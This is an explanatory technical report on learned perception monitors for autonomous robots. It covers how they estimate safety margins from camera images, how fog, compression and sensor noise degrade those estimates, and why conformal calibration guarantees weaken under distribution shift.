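# Learned perception monitors for autonomous robots: what can be assured when fog, compression and sensor noise change the input

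## What a learned predicate monitor is

A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside a robot's main software and checks, many times a second, whether the robot is following a stated safety rule. When the check fails, the robot slows down, stops or hands control to a person. Aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants use the same arrangement. Because the monitor can be far simpler than the system it monitors, engineers may be able to prove that it will intervene when the controller goes wrong, even if the controller is too complicated to prove correct.

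This gets harder on a robot that navigates by camera, because the safety rule is about people and distances in the physical scene and the camera delivers only pixels. The robot usually turns pixels into distances with a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions. A learned predicate monitor is a monitor built around such a network. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the scene, such as "clearance is at least 1 m". The monitor estimates predicates from images while the robot runs and reports whether the safety rule made up of them holds.

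Not every robot needs a learned predicate monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a human. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the braking distance. This is not enough when the rule depends on what the obstacle is. A car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down behind a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal cannot distinguish the two. A car that stopped for everything would be of little use. Nor can anyone write a collision rule directly in terms of pixel values.

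A monitor for a self-driving car should be simple enough to verify, catch real dangers, and not intervene when there are none. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a conventional monitor cannot do all three. In snow, for instance, a lidar (laser-ranging) monitor either brakes for snowflakes, filters them out crudely and loses real obstacles with them, or uses a filter too complex to verify. Cameras make the problem worse because the monitor itself then generally needs neural networks. Designers of learned predicate monitors accept that the monitor will be too complex to verify and try to regain some assurance with statistics.

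### From the scene to a verdict

A mobile robot crossing a pedestrian path might have to satisfy the rule "clearance has stayed at or above 1 m for the last five frames", where clearance is the distance to the nearest person and a frame is one camera image. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) tests learned monitors on a similar case, a simulated crossroad where a robot heads for its goal while three pedestrians converge. The safe distance is 1.0 m, and the monitor receives overhead images only 64 pixels square.

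A camera records the scene, in which the robot and the people have definite positions, as an image, and the monitor has no other information about where anyone is. A learned encoder, the monitor's central neural network, compresses the last few images into a short list of numbers, 128 of them in the crossroad monitor. A final part of the network uses that list to estimate a margin for each predicate. Ordinary arithmetic then combines the margins over time as the rule prescribes and produces the verdict. This arithmetic is exact, so a wrong verdict must come from the image or the network.

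A margin is the distance between a measured quantity and its limit. A clearance of 1.4 m has a margin of +0.4 m against the 1 m limit, and a clearance of 0.9 m has a margin of −0.1 m. The sign shows whether the predicate holds, and the size shows by how much it holds or fails. Researchers in temporal logic, the formal language for rules about how things change over time, call this quantity "robustness", and *RTAMT* (2020), which describes a monitoring tool, uses the term "robustness degree". This report uses "margin" because "robustness" in machine learning means resistance to degraded inputs.

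Estimating a margin from an image is the fragile step. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, point out that even a simple predicate such as "the robot is near the obstacle" needs an extra classifier, detector or hand-built feature extractor, each of which can be brittle or poorly calibrated. They instead define the predicate by how closely the encoder's output for the current image matches its output for a reference image. This removes a module, but the margin is no longer in metres, and someone still has to decide how close the match must be for the predicate to hold.

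### Five frames, one mistake

The rule for the crossing covers five frames, so the monitor must combine five margins into one. It takes the minimum for "always", because the condition must hold in every frame, and the maximum for "at some time", because one frame is enough. Within a frame, it combines predicates the same way, using the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this as the most common convention in testing and monitoring. That paper treats a margin of exactly zero as inconclusive, while Hoxha and colleagues count it as satisfying the rule.

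Here is the crossing with invented numbers. The network gets four frames exactly right and overestimates the clearance in the fourth by 0.3 m.

| Frame | True clearance (m) | True margin (m) | Estimated margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| "Always" (minimum) | | −0.1 | +0.1 |
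| "At some time" (maximum) | | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The robot actually broke the rule in frame 4, but the monitor takes the minimum of its estimates, gets +0.1 m and reports that the rule holds. This is a false safe verdict, the error that matters most. The opposite error is a false alarm, a report of a possible violation where there is none. This report uses these names because "false positive" has conflicting meanings in the literature: in Ferreira and colleagues' survey it is a good input that the monitor rejected, while in Hoxha and colleagues' results it is a violation that the monitor passed as safe. Avoiding false safe verdicts is not enough, since a robot that never moves would have none. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) says a good monitor should make the system safer without reducing its availability, meaning its ability to do its job.

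Estimation errors affect the minimum and the maximum differently. "Always" takes the minimum over the frames, so overestimates hide a violation only if they lift every violating frame to zero or above. A person who stays too close for all five frames is therefore harder to miss than one who is too close in only one. A single underestimated frame, however, can cause a false alarm. "At some time" takes the maximum, so a single overestimated frame can wrongly satisfy a rule such as "the crossing has been clear at some time in the last five frames", while a false alarm requires underestimates that push every satisfying frame below zero.

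The protection that "always" gives against false safe verdicts depends on errors differing from frame to frame. Fog affects all five frames, so it may push all five estimates in the same direction.

The two operations never enlarge an error, a property Hoxha and colleagues rely on. If every margin that enters the rule is within 0.3 m of its true value, the margin of the whole rule is also within 0.3 m of its true value. How far to trust a verdict therefore depends on how wrong the individual estimates can be.

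### Training, calibration and the missing labels

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its estimates match the correct answers, called labels, on a collection of examples. Good results on those examples prove little, because the network was adjusted to match them. Developers therefore use separate labelled data, the calibration set, to measure the finished network's errors and set a safety allowance. Hoxha and colleagues trained their crossroad monitor on 5,000 simulated runs and calibrated it on another 1,000.

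The usual way to set the allowance is conformal prediction, which uses the errors on the calibration set to compute a bound with a guaranteed coverage. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the bound holds. With 90 per cent coverage guaranteed, the true margin lies at or above the monitor's lower bound in at least nine cases out of ten. The allowance, which the monitor subtracts from its estimate, is called the conformal radius. With a radius of 0.3 m, the +0.1 m in the table becomes −0.2 m, and Hoxha and colleagues' monitor would report "uncertain" instead of a false "safe".

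The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the cases met in use to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) stress in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that even then the guarantee holds on average over many runs, not for any particular run. Hoxha and colleagues treat whole runs as the exchangeable items, which is sensible because neighbouring frames of one run are too alike to count as separate cases.

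Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a system and the data it receives in use. Suppose the developers calibrated the crossing robot in clear weather, and fog now makes the pedestrian appear half a metre farther off in every frame. The estimated margins become 1.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 m. Subtracting the radius from the minimum, 0.4 m, leaves 0.1 m, so the verdict is "safe". The true margin is still −0.1 m, because the clear-weather radius is too small to cover the error in fog.

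Nobody can catch this kind of error by checking the monitor's answers as the robot runs. In *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) note that correct labels are not available during this phase. The label for the crossing is the true clearance, and obtaining it requires a better source than the monitor's own estimate, such as a simulator that holds every position exactly, a laboratory tracking system, or a person who reviews the recording afterwards. A robot that carried such an instrument would not need to estimate clearance from images. A second sensor can provide a partial check by comparing two estimates, for example by testing whether lidar points agree with the road surface that a camera network has marked out.

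Experience also teaches an operator less about false safe verdicts than about false alarms. Someone is likely to notice when a false alarm stops the robot with nobody in its way, but after most false safe verdicts the pedestrian walks on unhurt and the log shows a normal crossing.

### Other programs called monitors

The word "monitor" covers programs that do different jobs, and the crossing robot might run several in fog. Its predicate monitor, the only one whose output concerns the pedestrian, estimates clearance and reports whether the 1 m rule holds. A shift detector examines the incoming images, or signals inside the network, and reports whether they have left the calibrated range or whether the network's estimates have probably become unreliable. An ODD monitor compares the robot's circumstances with its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, including weather, that its makers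 designed it for. It might report that the robot should not be out in fog at all.

This section is about the predicate monitor. Engineers often propose shift detectors and ODD monitors to protect it, reasoning that if a separate check can establish that conditions are still normal, the predicate monitor's calibration still applies and so does its verdict. Much of the research on monitoring learned perception is about these protective checks. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) explains why: it is very hard to specify from first principles what correct output from a vision network would be, so researchers test indirectly, by measuring how far the current data lie from the training data.

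That indirect test can mislead in both directions, because a network may cope well with unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. For this reason, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates programs that look for unusual inputs from programs that look for signs of failure in the network's internal signals or output. Both count as shift detectors in the broad sense used above, but their alarms mean different things.

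Their own test case, a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, also shows how an ODD monitor can miss the conditions that its ODD excludes. The ODD required clear daylight and no fog, but the data recorded only the aircraft's position and attitude, not the weather. The monitor therefore checked only whether the aircraft was inside the permitted approach cone. When the researchers added artificial fog, blur and noise to the images, position and attitude did not change, so the monitor could not detect the difference. A delivery robot whose ODD monitor consists of a map and a clock could not detect these changes either.

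### The shared camera

The main difficulty is that the monitor may use the same camera as the system it guards. If fog hides a pedestrian, the planner finds a free path, the monitor estimates ample clearance from the same image and approves, and the robot drives on. The monitor's approval is therefore very weak evidence that the path is clear. *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a 2026 review, describes such a system as "still running, still confident, and still acting" on an invalid picture of the world.

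Safety engineers call this common cause failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) warns of it for this arrangement, in which a learned sensor and its guard rely on similar input data. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.) The paper's template also keeps machine learning out of the guards, because it could make their behaviour impossible to verify. A learned predicate monitor departs from that advice because it uses machine learning in a guard.

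A calculation in the same work shows how much a majority vote depends on sensors making independent errors. If five sensors each miss 10 per cent of objects independently, the vote misses only 0.9 per cent. If all five miss the same objects, the vote misses 10 per cent, the same as a single sensor. Real systems lie somewhere in between. Bloomfield and colleagues expect errors caused by rain to differ from sensor to sensor, and so to be fairly easy to notice, whereas an object absent from the training data may cause every sensor to fail in the same way. That is plausible for separate sensors but less reassuring for two networks that share a camera. The networks may make different mistakes on a poor image, but neither can detect a pedestrian who has left no usable trace in the pixels.

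Changing the monitor's design does not remove its dependence on the sensors. Jackson and colleagues propose that the main system give its monitor a certificate, a selection of signed sensor readings showing that the proposed action is safe. The monitor would then only have to check this evidence, rather than interpret a scene. This takes the neural networks out of the part of the system that must be trusted, but leaves the sensors in it.

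A shift detector that uses the same camera has a somewhat better chance than the predicate monitor of detecting that something is wrong. Fog that hides the pedestrian and ruins the clearance estimate also lowers the contrast of the whole image, which the detector may pick up. Dense fog is hard to miss, but mild compression or sensor noise could shift a network's estimates by a few decimetres while every measure the detector uses stays within its normal range.

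## What fog, compression and sensor noise do to an image

A nuisance changes the image but not the scene. A pedestrian 0.9 m from the robot in clear air is still 0.9 m away in fog, so the correct verdict stays the same. Fog alters the light before it reaches the lens, noise arises mostly in the sensor, and compression happens later, in software. Each removes different information, so each degrades different predicates first.

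### Fog and distance

Fog droplets deflect some of the light travelling from a pedestrian to the camera, so less of it arrives. They also deflect daylight from elsewhere into the lens, which lays a pale veil over the pedestrian. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added artificial fog to photographs of city streets with the standard model of both effects, Koschmieder's law:

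I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−β·d)

J is the brightness of a point in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the fraction of the point's light that reaches the camera. It decreases as the point's distance d from the camera increases, and β measures how thick the fog is.

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t has dropped to 5 per cent. Because exp(−3) is about 0.05, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. Fog means a visibility below 1 km, so β is at least 0.003 per metre. At 100 m visibility, β is 0.03 per metre.

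Suppose a pedestrian's coat has brightness 50, the wall directly behind it has brightness 150, and the fog has brightness 200. From 10 m away, the coat appears as 89 and the wall as 163, so the difference between them falls from 100 levels to 74. From 50 m, they appear as 167 and 189, a difference of 22. The fog adds the same amount of brightness to both, so the difference shrinks in proportion to t.

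| Distance from camera | Contrast left at 300 m visibility | At 100 m | At 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 10 m | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 30 m | 74% | 41% | 17% |
| 50 m | 61% | 22% | 5% |

Even thick fog therefore removes almost none of the image information needed to check a rule about people within a metre of the camera. If such fog caused a half-metre shift in the clearance estimate for a person that close, the error would come mostly from the network.

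Predicates about distant objects are harder to evaluate in fog. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. Under the rule "time to collision is at least 3 seconds", a vehicle closing at 10 m/s must measure objects 30 m away, which keep 41 per cent of their contrast when visibility is 100 m. A faster vehicle must measure objects farther away, which keep less contrast.

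The monitor also needs the closing speed, which it must calculate from the change in estimated distance between frames. At ten frames a second and 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 1 m per frame. If one distance estimate is half a metre too long and the next is half a metre too short, the calculated speed is 20 m/s. If the errors occur in the opposite order, it is zero. When an object disappears completely in the fog, the network has no distance to estimate, so the predicate may look satisfied.

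All this assumes that the camera is on the robot. Hoxha and colleagues' crossroad monitor estimates seven predicates from overhead images, including clearance in several directions, arrival at the goal and a speed margin. From directly above, every part of the crossing is at nearly the same distance from the lens, so fog would weaken the evidence for all seven about equally, and nearby clearance would be no easier to estimate than the rest.

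### Compression and small objects

Uncompressed colour video of 1280 by 720 pixels at 30 frames a second takes about 660 megabits per second, too much for many recorders and radio links. Compression reduces this rate by discarding detail that people barely notice.

A JPEG encoder, which compresses still images, splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which run from a flat tone to fine checks. This conversion loses nothing apart from tiny rounding errors. The encoder then loses information through quantisation, dividing the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounding the result to a whole number. A coarse pattern of strength 130 with a step of 16 becomes 8, and the decoder restores it as 128. A fine pattern of strength 14 with a step of 40 becomes 0 and disappears. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which remove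 more of the fine patterns, and at very low settings the block edges appear as lines that are not in the scene.

Video formats such as H.264 and H.265 compress further by using the similarity between frames. The encoder predicts each block from a shifted patch of a frame it has already coded, then transforms and quantises only the difference. If the difference rounds to zero, the decoder repeats the predicted patch. The encoder occasionally sends a complete frame that doesn't depend on any other, but between these frames an error can carry over from one frame to the next.

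Small, distant objects consist largely of fine detail that compression discards. In a 1280-pixel-wide image with a 90-degree horizontal view, a pedestrian 50 m away is about 22 pixels tall and 6 wide, which is narrower than one compression block. A pedestrian walking across the view at that distance moves about 0.6 pixels per frame. At a low bit rate, the encoder may round such a small change to zero, so the pedestrian seems to stand still and then jump. This makes any estimate of speed unreliable.

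Compression also affects distance estimates. A network that judged distance from apparent height would misplace this pedestrian by about 2.4 m if the outline lost one pixel of height. At 10 m, where the pedestrian is 109 pixels tall, the same loss would cause an error of about 9 cm. So compression, like fog, has little effect on estimates of clearance to nearby objects.

Compression can enter a robot's data at several points, starting with the training set. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) describes driving clips from a camera that records H.264 video at no more than 130 megabits per second. The camera's images would take about 6 gigabits per second uncompressed, so even the "clean" clips are heavily compressed. A network trained on such recordings faces a distribution shift when it receives uncompressed frames on the robot, even in perfect weather.

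Robots with several cameras may also compress images to fit them onto a shared onboard network. In remote operation, the video crosses a mobile link whose capacity varies and which can lose data. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) simulates compression with H.265 artefacts at various settings, and transmission errors with bit errors from an imperfect channel. A monitor on the robot can avoid the radio link by reading the frames before they are sent, while a monitor in the control room has to work with whatever arrives.

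### Noise and darkness

A camera sensor in effect counts photons, the particles of light, which arrive at random. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average is typically off by 100, or 1 per cent, while one that collects 100 is typically off by 10, or 10 per cent. This photon noise, also called shot noise, comes from the light itself, so better electronics cannot remove it. Read noise comes from the circuits that turn the collected charge into a number. It is about as large in dark pixels as in bright ones, so it mainly affects the dark parts of an image.

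Cameras respond to low light by amplifying the signal, and Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning*, give a formula for what this achieves:

signal-to-noise ratio = L / √(L + p² + q²/g²)

L is the average number of photons, p is the read noise from before the amplifier, q is the read noise from after it, and g is the gain. A dark pixel with 25 photons, p = 1 and q = 20 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.2 without amplification. A gain of 16 raises the ratio to 4.8, because the amplifier strengthens the signal before most of the read noise is added. More gain hardly helps, since photon noise alone limits the ratio to 5, and too much gain turns the bright parts of the scene white. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs motion. At Aher's typical night setting of one fortieth of a second, a car moving at 10 m/s travels 25 cm while the shutter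 is open.

Noise does the most damage in the darkest parts of the image, which may be close to the robot. A person in black clothing two metres away at night may return less light than a lit sign at 50 m. Noise can therefore make estimates of nearby clearance unreliable, whereas fog mostly leaves them intact. Distant people are still the hardest case, because they tend to be both dimmer and smaller, as Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making the Discrete Continuous*.

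Many tests use simpler noise, drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that is the same for every pixel. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), for example, tests a driving model with Gaussian noise at standard deviations from 10 to 70, presumably on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. Such noise is as strong in a sunlit sky as in a shadow, whereas photon noise varies with brightness. It also lacks banding (faint lines across whole rows of pixels), which *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) includes in its noise model. A network could mistake these lines for edges far more easily than it could isolated specks.

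The stage at which the tester adds noise also matters. According to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), earlier methods commonly add it to the finished colour image. In a real camera, the noise is present before the image is processed, and processing changes it. Filling in the missing colours at each pixel and smoothing away grain both spread a pixel's error to its neighbours, producing blotches several pixels wide, about the width of a pedestrian at 50 m.

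Pais and colleagues used raw sensor data to darken real photographs while keeping the noise physically correct. Their person detector had seemed to cope with darkness on ordinary test images, but fewer than 100 people in those images were dark enough to average below 100 electrons per pixel. On the artificially darkened images, without extra gain, the detector found nobody below about 3.5 electrons. Dimming every pixel without correcting the noise was simpler but matched real dark images less well.

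### How benchmarks grade severity

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known template for testing these effects. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, including fog, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, to ordinary photographs at five severities each. The corruptions leave the scene unchanged, so the original labels still hold and a tester can attribute any new error to the corruption.

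Its fog, however, is a random cloud texture unrelated to distance, so a person at 2 m gets the same haze as a person at 50 m. That is acceptable for testing whether a network can name the object in a photograph, but it is a poor test of a predicate that depends on distance. *RoboDepth* (2023), a benchmark for networks that estimate distance in driving scenes, still takes its fog from a toolkit of this kind.

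Sakaridis and colleagues built the Foggy Cityscapes dataset by applying Koschmieder's law to photographs, using a distance for every pixel. Its five versions have β values of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m. The distances come from stereo cameras and contain errors and holes that the researchers had to fill. Fog added to sunny photographs looked unconvincing because the sharp shadows remained, so the researchers selected 550 suitable images for a refined set.

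A method that needs less computation can be badly wrong at short range. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) assumes that distance increases steadily from zero at the bottom of the image to 160 m at the top. If a pedestrian stands just in front of the camera with their head halfway up the image, the software treats the head as 80 m away. At 100 m visibility, the simulated head keeps 9 per cent of its contrast, when it should keep more than 90 per cent. A monitor that failed a test on such images might still work well in real fog.

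Fog severity labels mean different things in different datasets. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) defines "heavy" fog as a visibility of 300 to 500 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call roughly 500 m light and roughly 100 m heavy. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, call 150 m moderate and treat anything above 300 m as mild haze. At 50 m from the camera, the fogs labelled "heavy" leave between 22 and 74 per cent of the contrast. A claim that a monitor works in heavy fog is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the visibility in metres.

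Other benchmarks set severity by how much the picture changes. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) adjusts most corruptions until the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images, falls to about 0.7. For noise the target is about 0.2, because the index reacts more strongly to noise than to blur. This makes the corruptions look roughly equally severe, but the index is a poor measure of danger. The pedestrian at 50 m takes up about 1/7,000 of the image, so a corruption could erase that person with almost no effect on the score.

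### What the synthetic versions leave out

This simple form of Koschmieder's law assumes uniform fog and even daylight. Real fog drifts in patches, which some simulators imitate by randomly varying its density. At night, fog glows around headlights and street lamps, so A is no longer constant. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) handles this by tracing light through a virtual foggy scene and then simulating the lens, sensor and image processing. This is much closer to how a real image forms, but it requires a complete 3D model of the scene.

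Software that adds fog to a finished photograph keeps the exposure that the camera set in clear air. A real camera would readjust its exposure in fog, changing the brightness and noise of the whole image. Onboard processing is also hard to imitate because it differs from camera to camera. *ELVIS* (2025), which simulates low-light video, leaves out the artefacts of compression and in-camera noise reduction for this reason. A water droplet on the lens blurs the same patch of every image, wherever the robot looks. Some benchmarks include droplets or spatter, but usually as a separate corruption added to dry-weather images.

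DRIVE-C applies its 12 corruptions one at a time, which may be its most serious omission. A delivery robot on a foggy evening faces fog, darkness and a compressed video link together, and these make each other worse. For example, a fine pattern in a JPEG block might have a strength of 50 in clear air. JPEG divides this by a step size, here 40, and rounds the result to 1, which keeps most of the pattern. In fog with 100 m visibility, the same pattern seen from 50 m away has a strength of only 11. This rounds to 0, so compression removes the faint outline that the fog had left. Fog and noise combine in a similar way. Xie and colleagues stretched the contrast of a real foggy photograph and found more noise where the fog was thicker, because restoring a weak signal also amplifies the noise.

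### Minutes of fog, single frames of noise

Fog can last for minutes or hours. At ten frames a second, ten minutes of fog affects 6,000 consecutive frames, whereas the pattern of pixel noise changes with every frame. This difference matters for rules that combine frames.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 0.9 m away for five frames, and the rule requires at least 1 m throughout. The monitor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and is as likely to be too high as too low. In any single frame, the chance of an estimate of 1 m or more is about 16 per cent. If the errors are independent, as with idealised pixel noise, the chance that the monitor wrongly reports all five frames as safe is about 1 in 10,000. If fog causes the same error in all five frames, the chance is still 16 per cent. Averaging over more frames would reduce independent errors but not an error that all the frames share.

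Real noise is more harmful than this calculation suggests. The noise pattern changes from frame to frame, but the darkness that causes it lasts all night, and a network may err in the same direction on every grainy image. Noise reduction that blends successive frames also makes their errors correlated, as does video compression.

Benchmarks only partly reproduce how fog and noise change over time. Oei and colleagues correctly make fog evolve smoothly and draw noise separately for each frame. But DRIVE-C's clips last 4.3 seconds, which is long enough to test a five-frame rule and far too short to include fog rolling in or a lens slowly misting over. If a robot takes ten seconds to cross a path, ten minutes of fog can cause much the same error in 60 consecutive crossings.

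## What calibration guarantees in theory, and when the guarantee lapses

A developer sets the conformal radius from errors that the monitor made on past runs. If the runs in deployment resemble those, a short counting argument guarantees the coverage, regardless of how the network works. Fog invalidates one step of that argument. Researchers have proposed several repairs, but each needs some information about the fog that a robot may be unable to get.

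### From sorted errors to a bound

The usual procedure is split conformal prediction, named after the split between training and calibration data. Suppose the crossing robot's developers have 1,000 calibration runs with known true clearances and want 90 per cent coverage.

1. For each run, subtract the true margin of the rule from the estimated margin. The result, the score, is the amount by which the monitor overestimated safety. An underestimate gives a negative score.
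2. Sort the 1,000 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − α) and round up, where n is the number of runs and α is the permitted failure rate. Here 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so the 901st score is the conformal radius.
4. In use, subtract the radius from each new estimated margin to get the lower bound.

The score is one-sided because only overestimates can cause a false safe verdict. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, use the same score for monitors that predict whether a robot will satisfy a temporal rule. (STL stands for signal temporal logic.)

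The procedure works because, if the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, its unobservable score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions in a sorted list of the old and new scores. The chance that it is among the lowest 901 is 901/1,001, just over 90 per cent. When it is, the overestimate is no larger than the radius, so the bound holds.

The argument doesn't require the network to be accurate or its errors to follow a bell curve. An inaccurate network gets a larger radius and reports "uncertain" more often. Nine runs are enough for a valid 90 per cent bound, 99 for a 99 per cent bound and 999 for a 99.9 per cent bound. With fewer runs, the position calculated in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, and the only valid radius is infinite.

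The guaranteed 90 per cent coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected, so one monitor's true coverage can be higher or lower, especially if its calibration set is small. True coverage is typically within about one percentage point of 90 per cent with 1,000 independent runs, and within about three points with 100.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Hoxha and colleagues distinguish two guarantees for a monitor that gives many verdicts during a run. The stronger one gives a 90 per cent probability that the bound holds throughout the run, while the weaker one gives that probability only for a single moment picked at random. The difference matters at a crossing, where a monitor that fails for one second of every ten-second run, always when the pedestrian is closest, still satisfies the weaker guarantee. Developers can obtain the stronger one by scoring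 each calibration run by its largest overestimate.

Even the stronger guarantee provides little assurance about dangerous runs in particular. A false safe verdict can occur only when the bound fails, so at most 10 per cent of all runs contain one. But if pedestrians come too close in 2 per cent of runs, a monitor could pass every one of those runs as safe and still have 98 per cent coverage. To limit the share of violations that the monitor misses, the developers would have to calibrate on violations alone, and they may have recorded very few.

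### Half a metre of fog

Suppose the monitor's overestimates in clear weather are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.312 m, which gives a 90 per cent radius of 0.40 m. If fog adds 0.50 m to every estimate, the bound holds only when the rest of the error is −0.10 m or lower, which happens about 37 per cent of the time. For a pedestrian 0.9 m away, the chance of a false safe verdict rises from about 5 per cent to 50 per cent.

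The counting argument fails because the new score is no longer equally likely to take any position in the list, as scores from foggy inputs cluster near the top.

Such a change can reduce coverage by at most the total variation distance between the error distributions in clear weather and in fog. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) derives this bound. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, such as "the overestimate is at most 0.40 m". It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the example, the distance is about 0.58, so coverage in fog must be at least 90 − 58 = 32 per cent. The actual coverage is 37 per cent, not much above this minimum.

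The distance does not depend on the direction of the shift. If fog made every pedestrian look half a metre closer, the distance would also be 0.58, but coverage would rise to almost 100 per cent and the problem would be false alarms instead.

The bound is hard to use in practice because it requires the distribution of errors in fog, and measuring errors requires labels. The distance between clear and foggy images can be measured without labels, and it can safely replace the distance between errors if the relation between images and true clearances stays the same, because the errors then differ no more than the images do. But clear and foggy images are so easy to tell apart that the distance between them is close to 1, which reduces the floor on coverage to zero.

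### The average can look fine

If 5 per cent of the robot's crossings take place in fog, its overall coverage is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 37, or about 87 per cent. The calibration is correct in clear weather but fails in nearly two out of three foggy crossings. An operator who saw only the overall figure might conclude that the calibration was slightly off.

Including fog in the calibration set does not guarantee 90 per cent coverage in fog. Suppose that 5 per cent of runs are foggy in both calibration and use, and that the two match in every other way. The radius rises only to about 0.45 m. Overall coverage is 90 per cent, as promised, but coverage in fog is about 44 per cent. The guarantee holds because the runs are exchangeable, but it applies to all runs taken together, not to foggy runs separately.

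Calibration cannot, in general, provide a guarantee for every individual image. Correia and Louizos cite proofs of this by Vovk (2012) and by Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021). Roughly, the robot never sees exactly the same image twice, so the calibration data contain no evidence about the error on a new image without an assumption about how errors vary between similar images. A guarantee for a broad group such as "all foggy crossings" is possible, but the developers need labelled runs from that group.

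No method can guarantee useful coverage under an arbitrary shift. Two worlds could have the same clear-weather data and the same foggy images, but with the pedestrians in those foggy images where the network places them in the first world and a metre closer in the second. The monitor would receive identical data in both worlds and so give the same bounds, and bounds that are tight in the first would be wrong in the second. More computation or more unlabelled images would not help, so a guarantee requires either an assumption about the shift or labelled data from the new conditions.

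### A budget for the shift

Robust conformal prediction requires a shift budget, which is the largest distance expected between the calibration data and the data in use. Zhao and colleagues adapt the method from Cauchois and colleagues (2020). When the distance is total variation, developers add the budget to the target coverage and then read off the radius as before. For a 90 per cent target and a budget of 0.05, they take the 951st of the 1,000 scores instead of the 901st, and the radius in the example grows from 0.40 to 0.51 m.

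If the budget reaches the permitted failure rate, here 0.10, no score in the list is large enough and the radius becomes infinite. Fog in the example needs a budget of 0.58, so the monitor would report "uncertain" at every crossing, which is safe but useless. The largest constant overestimate this method could handle at 90 per cent coverage is just under 8 cm.

This result is partly due to the choice of distance. Total variation measures how much probability moves, not how far. If an engineer knew that fog never adds more than 0.50 m to the error, adding 0.50 m to the radius would restore 90 per cent coverage with a radius of 0.90 m. Zhao and colleagues' theorem also allows other distances, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a finite radius in principle. But for the fog in the example, the divergence is about 1.28, and a 90 per cent guarantee would require nearly ten million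 calibration runs.

The published experiments involve much smaller shifts. Zhao and colleagues first simulated an F-16 that had to stay above 60 feet, and increased the standard deviation of the noise on its altitude from 3 feet in calibration to 3.5 feet in the test. They aimed for 80 per cent coverage with a budget of 0.142, which moves the radius from the 1,601st to the 1,885th of 2,000 scores. Over 50 repetitions, the method that bounds the whole rule reached 80 per cent only with this correction. Another version bounds each predicate separately so that an engineer can see which one might fail. It reached 80 per cent even without the correction, because its bounds are looser.

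In their other test, a simulated robot arm carried a box past a human inspector, and the shift moved the range of the box's starting positions by 1 cm along each horizontal axis. The estimated budgets were 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the predicate-by-predicate versions. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to rules about groups of robots, such as "every drone stays within reach of another". Its simulated swarm flew among 14 obstacles at a reference speed of 6 in calibration and 5.9 in the test. In all these experiments, the monitor received positions and speeds directly, without a camera or image network. The results show that the mathematics works for mild shifts, but the tests did not include fog.

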